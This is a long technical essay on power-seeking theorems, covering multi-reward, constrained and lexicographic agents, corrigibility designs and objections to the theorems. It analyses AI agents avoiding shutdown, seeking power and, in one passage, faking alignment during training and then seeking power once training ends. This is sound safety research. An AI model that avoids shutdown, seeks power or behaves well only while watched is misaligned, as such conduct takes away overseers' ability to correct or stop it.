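The theorem's condition on the full set of options C prevents it from giving a 2-fold tendency in the second row. If C contains all three outcomes, the choice does not depend on expected utilities alone, since Pac-Man never picks the cherry however much it is worth. If C contains only the ghost and the apple, swapping ghost and cherry changes C. That leaves the swap of ghost and apple, which works in both directions and produces the three-to-three split.

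If the two rewards are permuted independently, the minimum of 4 leads to death in 12 of the 36 tables and to survival in 24. The original ratio returns because the ghost is now as likely as any fruit to be infeasible.

### Counting feasible outcomes

For an agent that strictly maximises over sure outcomes, the feasible set determines the split exactly. Let a be the number of feasible shutdown outcomes and b the number of feasible survival outcomes, and suppose that no two utilities are equal. The agent then survives in

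b / (a + b)

of the variants. Whichever utilities fall on the feasible outcomes, relabelling assigns the highest of them to each feasible outcome equally often. The infeasible outcomes don't affect the result.

With one shutdown outcome and 99 survival outcomes, the agent survives in 99% of variants. A constraint that removes 90 of the 99 survival outcomes lowers this share only to 90%. If there are a million survival outcomes and a constraint removes 99.9% of them, the agent still survives in 99.9% of variants.

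If designers try to exclude every survival outcome by name but miss one, the agent survives in half of the variants, and if they miss three, it survives in three quarters. Under this formula, excluding every survival outcome is therefore far more effective than excluding only some.

Several unrelated constraints can also shrink the feasible set. Suppose shutdown always satisfies the constraints and each of the other N − 1 outcomes does so with independent probability p. The agent's chance of shutdown is the average of 1/(b + 1), which works out as

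(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / (Np).

If there are 100 outcomes and each constraint rules out half of the survival outcomes at random, the probability p that a survival outcome meets every constraint is 1/2 with one constraint and 1/4 with two. The probability of shutdown is then 8% with three constraints, 31% with five and 51% with six. If shutdown were as likely as any other outcome to fail the constraints, instead of being exempt from them, its probability would never exceed 1%, provided the agent picks at random when no outcome is feasible.

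Whether a constraint allows shutdown depends on its kind. A limit on spending, damage or energy usually allows it, because a machine that is off spends nothing and breaks little. A minimum level of performance usually excludes it: if an agent must deliver at least 100 parcels, shutting down after 20 is infeasible, so a = 0 and the agent stays on under every goal it might pursue within the constraint. If an agent has both kinds of constraint, shutdown may satisfy the limit but still be infeasible because it falls short of the minimum.

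The formula also assumes that the agent cannot randomise. If the constraint applies to an average, a lottery between a feasible and an infeasible outcome can satisfy it. With the original table and a minimum of 4, a 60% chance of the ghost and a 40% chance of the cherry has expected rewards of (6, 4), and the first is higher than in the apple's (5, 5).

### Putting safety first

Designers can also rank the rewards in a strict order. An agent with *lexicographic* priorities compares options on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes such an agent as preferring an infinitesimal gain on the first priority to a large gain on the second, and gives critical safety requirements as a motivation. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that provably converge to policies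 with such priorities and uses them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

If all the rewards move together, the theorem applies, because the order depends only on expected reward vectors. For example, an agent that gives the second reward priority always chooses the outcome with (0, 10) and survives in four of the six variants. But when a designer ranks safety first, the safety scores usually describe particular outcomes, and only the task varies.

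Fixed safety scores act as a constraint. The agent uses its task reward to choose only among the outcomes with the highest safety score. If a of these outcomes are shutdown and b are survival, the agent survives in b/(a + b) of the variants. If shutdown alone has the highest score, the agent always shuts down. If an autopilot's safety scores in flight are 99.91% for continuing and 99.90% for switching off, it continues whatever its task is.

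The precision of the safety score therefore matters. Suppose shutdown has the top score and each of 99 survival outcomes is equally likely to have any score on the scale. Then the formula for random constraints applies, where p is one divided by the number of possible scores.

| Possible safety scores | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|
| 2 (pass or fail) | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

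A pass-or-fail score leaves about half of the survival outcomes tied with shutdown, and the task then favours survival almost as strongly as before. If the score has a thousand levels, few survival outcomes tie with shutdown, so the task rarely matters.

Precise scores are also sensitive to error. Suppose shutdown and nine survival outcomes are equally safe, but a learned model scores each with a small random error. The errors break the ties, and the agent always picks the outcome with the most favourable error. Shutdown has the highest score with probability 1/10, the same as its share of variants when all ten tie. But the errors now determine the choice for every task, so if a survival outcome scores highest, relabelling the task reward never leads to shutdown.

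Counting safety only up to a threshold avoids this, since all outcomes that reach the threshold tie. With a threshold of 4 on the second reward, (5, 5) and (0, 10) tie, so the rule picks (5, 5) for its higher first reward, as it did under the constraint. If no outcome reaches the threshold, the rule picks the one that comes closest, whereas a plain constraint leaves nothing to choose.

Training an agent to follow such a rule is difficult. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation, a recursion that much of reinforcement learning relies on, does not apply to them. Some also failed to reach the goal state. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, but an agent trained with the older methods may not make the choices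 that these counts assume.

### A corrigible agent with five ranked terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies fixed priorities to shutdown itself. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In the simplest version of the design, an assistant has an action in mind and can wait for a human's approval, act without approval or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order:

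1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Access to the off switch, which is a penalty for changing the expected chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if all the assistant's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which is a penalty of up to 1 for changing the expected values of a set of auxiliary rewards.
5. The task, whose utility lies between −B and B.

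The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower-priority terms cannot outweigh deference. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁. Acting instead of waiting can gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ from truthfulness, impact and the task, so one of Nayebi's conditions is that 2α₁ exceeds this sum. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this condition when B = 1, since 20 exceeds 19.

With these weights, the assistant waits regardless of the task utilities, so relabelling them cannot make it act without approval. The choice between waiting and acting is therefore not retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not cover decision-making that is not retargetable.

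Nayebi attributes this to keeping the five terms separate, and proves that no single reward function can satisfy all the criteria for corrigibility across a class of environments that includes opportunities to tamper with the reward. But a weighted sum with fixed weights is itself a single utility function. The deference term protects here because it stays with "wait" when the task changes. If the scores for the three moves were relabelled too, the +1 would fall on each move equally often. The assistant would then wait in a third of the variants, act without approval in another third and switch itself off in the rest.

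The power-seeking theorems still apply to what the assistant proposes while it waits. Nayebi shows that the assistant maximises the task utility subject to the first four terms. If ten proposals tie on those terms and nine would leave the assistant with more resources than the tenth, it proposes one of the nine under 90% of the relabelled task utilities. The human can refuse, so safety at this stage depends on the human noticing what the proposal would do.

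Weights also reproduce a strict order only when violations have a minimum size. Another of Nayebi's conditions requires α₄ to exceed 2Bα₅/|c|, where c is a constant between −1 and 0, so that an impact penalty of size |c| or more outweighs any possible task gain. For |c| = 0.5, the example weights satisfy the condition, since 5 is greater than 4. But an impact penalty of 0.3 lowers the score by only 1.5, while switching to a better task result can raise it by up to 2. The assistant could therefore accept a small impact unless every nonzero penalty is at least 0.5.

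In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate the five terms. Nayebi gives an upper bound on the probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact. The bound is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, multiplied by ε, which is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility. For the example weights, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the reciprocals sum to 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is 16%. The smallest margin contributes most of that, so raising the weight on deference alone would help little.

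Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, with a discount factor γ that sets how much the assistant values a reward one round later. The theorem assumes that each margin exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The third margin, |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is always below α₄, and M is always above 4α₄ because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and for the example weights γ must be below 0.9%. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but larger weights also raise M, so no choice of weights satisfies the assumption for an assistant that substantially values later rounds.

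## Randomised choices and plans of many steps

Most of the agents discussed so far make one choice and receive one outcome. An agent that acts over many steps follows a policy, and its reward depends on every state it passes through. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for such agents, assuming each maximises a single reward. The theorem's conditions concern the environment, so having several rewards doesn't change them. But the proof also uses a simplification that is valid only for a single reward, because an agent with several rewards may do best by choosing at random or dividing its time between states.

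### Policies as lotteries over states

In a Markov decision process with a discount rate γ, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The *visit distribution* of a policy lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. The entry for a state s is

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s after t steps).

If r lists the reward of each state, the policy's total discounted reward is fᵀr, which has the same form as the expected utility xᵀu. The entries of f sum to 1/(1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.9 and Pac-Man spends one step at the fork, then stays at the apple forever. His visit distribution has 1 for the fork and 9 for the apple. Dividing by the total of 10 gives a lottery with a 10% chance of the fork and a 90% chance of the apple.

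With several rewards, the policy's total reward vector is fᵀU, so the extended result applies, with states as the outcomes and visit distributions as the options.

Turner and colleagues compare two actions, a and a′, available in the same state. Each action has a set of visit distributions, one for each policy that begins with it. By their Proposition 6.9, if the set for a contains a copy of the set for a′, then at every discount rate there is a 1-fold tendency for a, rather than a′, to be optimal.

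Proposition 6.9 requires that, from the starting state, the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these two actions or an equivalent one. This condition serves the same purpose as the requirement that swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. It excludes the earlier example with two lotteries and a certain apple, where the third option reversed the tendency, because Pac-Man can reach the apple through a third action.

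Turner and colleagues say the symmetries this result requires are hard to satisfy. They prove a more widely applicable version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the states where these agents end up matter, and for any given state, most reward functions lead them to end up elsewhere. A robot may still pass through a state where it could have stayed, but shutdown has no way out, so a robot that doesn't end up there must never enter it. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on this model.

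### POWER and optimal actions

Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. For a state s and a distribution over reward functions R, their measure is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can achieve from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total to an average per step.

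Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only stay there. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

More POWER doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. The following map gives the same numbers as the paper's proof of Proposition B.1. Going north leads to a state where the agent can stay forever or move to a junction. Going north-east leads straight to the junction, from which the agent can settle in either of two other states. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can still settle in any of three places, and the junction has a POWER of 2/3. But going north is a detour unless the northern state is the best of the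 three, so the probability that it is optimal is only 1/3.

Proposition B.4 shows the same for orbits. From the northern state, an agent can settle anywhere it could have settled from the junction, so for most variants of any bounded reward distribution, going north leads to at least as much POWER. But going north doesn't tend to be optimal, because a distribution of independent, identically distributed rewards is the only member of its orbit, and under that distribution north-east is optimal twice as often as north. POWER averages how much an agent could gain, whereas the probability of being optimal ignores the size of the gain. If two actions lead to separate sets of final states and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal for long-run average reward.

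POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a version based on the policies the agent knows how to choose. In their example, the agent's starting state leads to five final states. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reliably reach three of them, and 5/6 once it can reliably reach all five.

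With several rewards, V* is undefined until designers choose how to combine them. Suppose they use maximin, which scores each state by its lowest reward, and each state has two independent uniform rewards. A terminal state then has an average score of 1/3. A choice between two terminal states gives an average of 7/15, provided the agent cannot randomise. More choice still means more POWER, since an extra option never lowers the best available score.

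### When a coin toss beats every sure outcome

An agent with one reward never needs to randomise, because tossing a coin between two policies gives the average of their values, which is never higher than the better of the two. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives the stronger known result that in an ordinary Markov decision process, a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state.

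Turner and colleagues therefore consider only deterministic policies, and they can discard some of those too in their proofs. They keep the visit distributions that are *non-dominated*, meaning that some reward function makes them uniquely best. This is a different sense of domination from Pareto dominance. Alternating between two states is never uniquely best, because staying in the better one is at least as good. Their Lemma E.10 shows that every reward function has at least one best distribution among the non-dominated ones, so discarding the others never changes the highest value. Their result that states with more options have more POWER needs a copy of only the non-dominated distributions.

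This shortcut fails for maximin. (The multi-reward figures below are not from Turner and colleagues.) Suppose the three reward vectors in the Pac-Man fork are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1), and Pac-Man maximises the lower of his two expected rewards. The best sure outcome is (1, 1), whose lower reward is 1. A fair coin toss between the other two gives expected rewards of (5, 5), and no other lottery does as well. Putting probability q on (1, 1) lowers the average of the two expected rewards to 5 − 4q, and the lower reward can't exceed that average.

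The next table gives Pac-Man's chance of death under three arrangements. In the second, the maze lets him move back and forth between the apple and the cherry, so his long-run rewards are averages of theirs. The ghost's vector takes each value in two of the six relabellings.

| Ghost's vector | Sure outcomes only | Can alternate between fruits | Can toss a coin at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
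| (0, 10) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When Pac-Man can toss a coin, he has an even chance of dying in four of the six relabellings and always survives in the other two. The 2-fold tendency holds, because survival is more likely than death in two relabellings and less likely in none. But his chance of death, averaged over the orbit, is one third, the same as when he cannot randomise.

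Alternating between the fruits removes the risk. Suppose the ghost gives (1, 1) and the two fruits give (10, 0) and (0, 10). Pac-Man then earns an average of (5, 5) by dividing his time equally between the fruits. He can't combine the ghost with the fruits in this way, because he can't go back for the fruit after he dies. An agent with one reward gains nothing from being able to alternate, so in this example a second reward strengthens the tendency to survive.

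### Copies of the full set

The opposite happens if the agent can still shut down after doing other things. Suppose a robot has ten steps, and in each one it can do one of two tasks or switch off permanently. Each step earns the reward vector for the task the robot does, or for being off.

When the robot has one reward, with three different values for the two tasks and being off, the best plan spends all ten steps on whichever has the highest value. Only three plans can therefore be uniquely best: doing the first task throughout, doing the second task throughout, or switching off at once. The robot stays on under four of the six relabellings. Someone who looked only among these three plans would find two copies of immediate shutdown and expect a maximin robot to have the same 2-fold tendency to stay on.

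Suppose now that the robot has the vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1), and maximises the lower of its two totals. If being off earns (0, 10) and the first task earns (10, 0), the best plan is to do the first task for five steps and then switch off, which earns (50, 50). The robot also ends up off in every other relabelling where being off earns (10, 0) or (0, 10), which makes four of the six. In the other two, it divides its time between the tasks and never switches off. It therefore ends up off under four relabellings and on under two, the reverse of the prediction.

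The prediction failed because no single reward makes working for five steps and then switching off the uniquely best plan. Applying the theorem to a maximin agent requires copies of every available plan, not only the non-dominated ones. The plans that don't end in shutdown do not include copies of all those that do. For example, swapping the second task with being off turns "four steps of the second task, then six steps off" into a plan that still ends in shutdown.

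The result also depends on what is counted. The robot can divide its ten steps among the two tasks and being off in any proportions, so relabelling leaves the set of possible time shares unchanged. The extended result then gives a 2-fold tendency to spend at least as much time on as off. This tendency holds through ties, since the robot spends exactly half its time off in four variants and none in the other two. The theorem covers the share of time the robot spends off, but not whether it ends up off for good, which is a large difference for anyone who relies on the off switch.

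### Why constraints can require randomising

Constrained agents have the same reason to randomise. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. The standard theory comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits most of the theorem it presents to that book.

The visit distributions of all policies, including randomised ones, form a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A single reward always has a maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A limit on an expected total cuts through the solid and can create new corners partway along its edges, where a policy mixes two deterministic ones. The best policy may then have to randomise. With K such limits, some best policy mixes at most K + 1 deterministic policies.

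With the same vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1), suppose Pac-Man maximises the first reward subject to an expected second reward of at least 4. The only sure outcome that meets this limit is (0, 10), which gives him none of the first reward. The best lottery is the earlier mix of 60% (10, 0) and 40% (0, 10). His chance of death is then 60% in the two variants where the ghost has (10, 0), 40% in the two where it has (0, 10), and zero in the other two. Survival is still the more likely outcome in four variants and death in two, as without lotteries, but he now risks death in four variants instead of two.

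Designers may prefer an agent that doesn't randomise, but finding its best policy is harder. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must find the fastest fixed route without running out of fuel. It reports that algorithms can efficiently compute the best randomised policy when the constraints limit expected totals. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A deterministic agent may therefore follow an approximation, and the four checks then apply to that approximation rather than to the best policy.

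### Goals that no single reward expresses

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that we usually cannot avoid these complications by finding a single reward that makes an ordinary agent behave like the maximin agent. They study *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Such a reward expresses a multi-objective task if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does.

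Their Theorem 1 shows that if any such reward exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also works. The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, by which a group's utility must, under certain conditions, be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate then show that four common objectives have no equivalent reward, apart from degenerate cases:

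- **Lexicographic priorities**, if at least two of the rewards rank policies in ways that are neither the same nor opposite, and neither is indifferent between all policies.
- **Maximin**, unless one reward is the lowest under every policy.
- **Counting how many thresholds a policy meets**, if some policies meet a threshold and others miss it.
- **Maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another**, unless the two rewards rank policies identically, or every policy satisfies the minimum, or none exceeds it.

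Skalse and Abate explain the maximin case with an agent that can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step. Its best choice may depend on how much of each it already has, whereas a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. A policy that ignores the past can still do well here by tossing a coin at every step, but no Markovian reward makes a randomised policy uniquely optimal. Their example is rock, paper, scissors, where any reward that makes it optimal to play all three with equal probability also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

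The same problem arises in the Pac-Man example. A fair coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is optimal under a single reward only if both outcomes have the same value, and then always choosing either one is just as good. An agent that breaks this tie in favour of the ghost is certain to die in four of the six relabellings, while the maximin agent has an even chance of surviving in those four.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal one. If the task is only to make one deterministic policy optimal, some Markovian reward always does it. Their result means that one can't apply the single-reward power-seeking theorem to most multi-objective agents by translating their goals into a single reward, but the proof for reward vectors needs no such translation.

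Skalse and Abate also study *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this in any one environment, but no single reward does so in every environment. A robot that has switched off can't return to the start by itself, so a penalty for breaking the instruction penalises shutdown, even though the instruction sounds like a safeguard against irreversible damage. The penalty follows from how the environment works, so it is a fixed component that favours staying on.

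### Whole trajectories as outcomes

In the one-step case, an agent that combines its rewards before averaging has an ordinary utility function over outcomes. Over many steps, this holds only if an outcome is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount rate is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards can rank all trajectories identically only if one reward's total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. So no Markovian reward can reproduce, for example, the logarithm of another reward's total, which economists use to model risk aversion.

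If outcomes are trajectories, each trajectory can have any utility, including the product or the minimum of its total rewards. Theorem A.13 then covers agents with such utilities, provided that the swaps leave the set of available lotteries over trajectories unchanged. These utilities can also describe goals about order and time. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) notes that safe reinforcement learning research usually uses discounted rewards and costs, which have limited ability to specify such goals. In one of its examples, the goal is to reach a target and never enter an unsafe state. A trajectory that does both is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. One action is always safe, while the other enters the unsafe state 40% of the time. The best policy chooses the second because it achieves the whole goal more often.

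The drawback is that relabelling now produces many goals that nobody would write down. The robot with ten steps and two tasks has 2,047 trajectories. It never switches off in 1,024 of them and switches off at some point in the other 1,023. If every trajectory has its own utility and relabelling can move these utilities freely, a maximiser avoids immediate shutdown under 2,046 of every 2,047 variants. But it stays on to the end in only 50.02% of them, compared with two thirds when each activity has a single reward. In nearly all the other variants, the robot works for a while and then switches off, which is never uniquely best under those simpler rewards.

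With ten tasks instead of two, the robot stays on to the end for 90% of the variants that move utilities among trajectories and 91% of those that move rewards among activities. The two ways of counting give similar results when there are many tasks, but not when there are few.

Skalse and Abate raise a practical objection to a similar step. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state records the path that led to it, a Markovian reward at the end of each path can reproduce any function of the total. But designers would have to know the environment in detail to write that reward, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

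Turner and Tadepalli use trajectories but avoid this problem. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, a training process turns a goal into a policy, and the policy and the game together determine the probability of each set of trajectories. They compare these sets, such as those that leave the first room and those that don't, but relabel only the goal that goes into training, so every variant is a goal of the same kind as the original. Designers can do the same with several rewards by moving reward vectors among states or activities and then counting the variants by what the agent does over the whole run. For the maximin robot, four variants end in shutdown and two do not.

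## What a passed test says about a real agent

A rule that passes the four checks tends to behave a certain way across the relabelled versions of a goal, but a real agent has only one goal. To predict what that agent will do, we need to know how likely each goal is, and most of the dispute over the power-seeking theorems is about this.

### From a count to a probability

If every variant in an orbit is equally likely to be the agent's goal, an n-fold tendency towards B means that the agent favours A with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The same bound holds for reward tables if joint relabelling leaves their probabilities unchanged.

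Favouring a set is different from choosing from it. Imagine a rule that picks the ghost for certain under one variant out of three and with probability 49% under the other two. It has a 2-fold tendency towards survival, yet Pac-Man dies 66% of the time on average. Rules that pass the four checks cannot do this if A and its n copies don't overlap. When all variants are equally likely, swapping A with a copy doesn't change how often the rule chooses from it, so the rule chooses from A and from each copy equally often. These n + 1 probabilities add up to at most 1, so the agent chooses from A at most 1/(n + 1) of the time. (This bound and the other worked figures below are not from the cited papers, except where the text credits them.)

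The odds change if some variants are more likely than others. Suppose n variants favour survival for each one that favours shutdown, and each shutdown variant is r times as likely as each survival variant. The agent then favours shutdown with probability r/(r + n). If n is 99, this probability is 1% when r is 1, 50% when r is 99 and 91% when r is 1,000.

### What training does to the odds

Training is unlikely to make all variants equally probable. Designers who reward Pac-Man for eating fruit want him to value the apple above the ghost, and their training would be useless if it produced the reverse just as often. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but he considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other. Turner and colleagues leave extending their results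 from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

Training can also make survival more likely than the count suggests, as it does when Pac-Man learns to like fruit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more worrying way this could happen. A policy with misaligned goals behaves as people want while it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. This earns it high rewards, which reinforce the goals that led it to behave that way. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. The argument assumes the policy already has broad misaligned goals, and it does not need a count of relabelled variants.

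The reward designers choose may also differ from the goal the agent learns. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards modify a network during training without ensuring that it pursues reward in new situations. For a trained agent, the test therefore applies to the whole training process, as in their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. They speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

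They also note that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power, and that designers sometimes want an agent to stay active, as with a robot that makes maps. They do not yet see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They expect, but do not prove, that a procedure that converges to a rule with the tendency will show it after finitely many steps.

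Thorstad argues that we can learn little about any given agent from facts about relabelled goals, because the agent maximises its own values and not permutations of them. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a state in another room, the agent goes there instead. He says that, on the most natural reading, the swap is supposed to show that the agent is lucky to want shutdown, since it could easily have had the swapped values.

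He doubts that it could. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the relabellings favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, a harmful act would be best under 18 of the 24 relabellings. But having these extra options makes him hardly more likely to commit a crime.

Whether extra outcomes matter depends on how training goes wrong. Thorstad's values come from a general concern for other people, which covers all the crimes at once, so in the formula above r grows with n. But suppose an agent has to learn separately that each harmful outcome is bad, and has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. With 100 such outcomes, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. More outcomes then mean more risk, even though the agent's goals are far from random.

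### A shutdown state with many rooms

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go to Dreamland.

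Suppose the agent can settle in any of ten states outside, and gives every state an independent random value. If the only alternative is a single shutdown state, it shuts down 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. If the alternative is instead a Dreamland of 90 states, it goes to sleep 90% of the time.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the prediction is right, designers can remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states alike, the chance falls back to 9%, but then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour. A similar objection applies to the many outcomes that supposedly make survival attractive.

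Adding rewards does not solve this problem. If every state can have its own reward vector, Dreamland contains the same copies whether the vectors have one entry or ten. One remedy is to treat states as different only if they have different reward vectors. If the vector records parcels delivered and energy used, 90 ways of counting sheep might share one vector. But this would also merge many survival states, like the thousand survival outcomes that shared a vector under adjustable weights. The remedy also requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which the theorems were meant to do without.

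### An agent that cares about other things

Thorstad's remaining objection applies most directly to agents with several objectives. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent might likewise find power useful without giving up everything else to get it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the stronger claim that agents will pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity.

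The extension to reward vectors shows that having several goals does not by itself make power less attractive. Suppose an agent can defer to people or take power in one of n ways. Each option has a task score between 0 and 1, taking power also carries a penalty of h on a second reward, and the agent maximises the sum of the two. If relabelling the options moves whole reward vectors, the penalty moves with the task score. Each option is then best equally often, so the agent defers in 1/(n + 1) of cases, whatever the size of h.

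The result changes if the penalty always stays with the ways of taking power. If the task scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and h is at most 1, the probability of deferring is

h + (1 − hⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

| Fixed penalty for taking power | Defers, 9 ways to take power | Defers, 99 ways to take power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 91% |
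| 1 | 100% | 100% |

As the number of ways to take power grows, the probability of deferring approaches h. Extra options therefore cannot cancel the effect of a fixed penalty, which fits Thorstad's experience with banks. But the penalty must apply to every way to take power, for the same reason that a constraint must exclude every survival outcome.

The objection therefore works for agents whose other values are strong enough and stay attached to the right outcomes. Thorstad does not claim to know that future agents will have such values. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad notes that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many final goals, including any concern for human welfare. Such a goal acts as a fixed penalty on catastrophe, which a goal indifferent to people does not provide.

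### Goals that fit the training data

The strongest reply to these objections drops the assumption that an agent could have any goal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind consider only goals consistent with training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited during training. They assume the agent learns one of these reward functions at random.

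The agent then enters a new situation from which it cannot reach any of its training states. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states it has never seen. The rewards of these unseen states have no effect on which actions were optimal in training, so swapping rewards among them always produces another goal in the set.

The proof uses *recurrent* states, which the agent can keep returning to. Let z be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent receives once, and s the reward of a recurrent state. Let V be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are not negative and that the discount factor is high enough for V to exceed 1. If shutting down is optimal, z must be at least s × V, so z is greater than s. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns s, while returning repeatedly to the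 recurrent state earns z × V, which is more, so the agent avoids shutdown.

Each such state that the agent can reach gives a different swap. With n of them, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the variants. The actual share is often higher, because the shutdown state gives its reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one state where the agent can stay forever, V is 10. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal only 5% of the time, although the guarantee allows up to 50%.

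This set isn't closed under every relabelling, since swapping the reward of a training state with that of an unseen one can change which actions were optimal in training. But Theorem 3.6 requires only that the swaps used in its proof stay within the set. Turner and Tadepalli define an orbit to include only variants among the goals under consideration. The second of the four checks is therefore stricter than necessary.

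Suppose an agent's goal is a table with a row for each state and a column for each objective, and training teaches the agent to apply one column correctly even in states it has never seen. Krakovna and Kramar do not consider this case, because their definition puts no limits on the rewards of unseen states. If the reliable column gives shutdown the same score as every other unseen state, swapping whole rows among those states keeps that column correct. The set of possible goals therefore stays closed under the swaps, and the agent still tends to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent that has reliably learned to be polite has no added reason to shut down if it can be equally polite on or off.

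If the reliable column scores shutdown differently, a swap makes that column wrong and removes the goal from the set, so the proof no longer applies. The result then depends on the size of the fixed score. Suppose the agent can settle in any of ten unseen states, with the same uniform rewards and discount factor as before, and has reliably learned a one-time bonus for shutting down when asked. A bonus of 1, equal to the largest reward for a single step, makes shutdown optimal less than once in a million cases. A bonus of 9 makes it optimal 62% of the time. Shutdown is always optimal only if the bonus is at least 10, or 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

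A penalty of 1 for every step the agent stays on against a request works at any discount factor, because staying on then never earns more than zero in total. The penalty also breaks the assumption that rewards are not negative. A reliably learned objective can therefore remove the tendency to stay on, but a one-time bonus for shutting down must outweigh everything the agent could earn by staying on.

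Agents do not always carry what they learned into new situations. Krakovna and Kramar cite an agent trained on the game CoinRun, where it learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in levels with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He notes that such examples often come from very simple systems, and expects broad training to make these errors rarer and smaller. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model can state the relevant value, but not that an agent built on it would act on that value in an unfamiliar situation.

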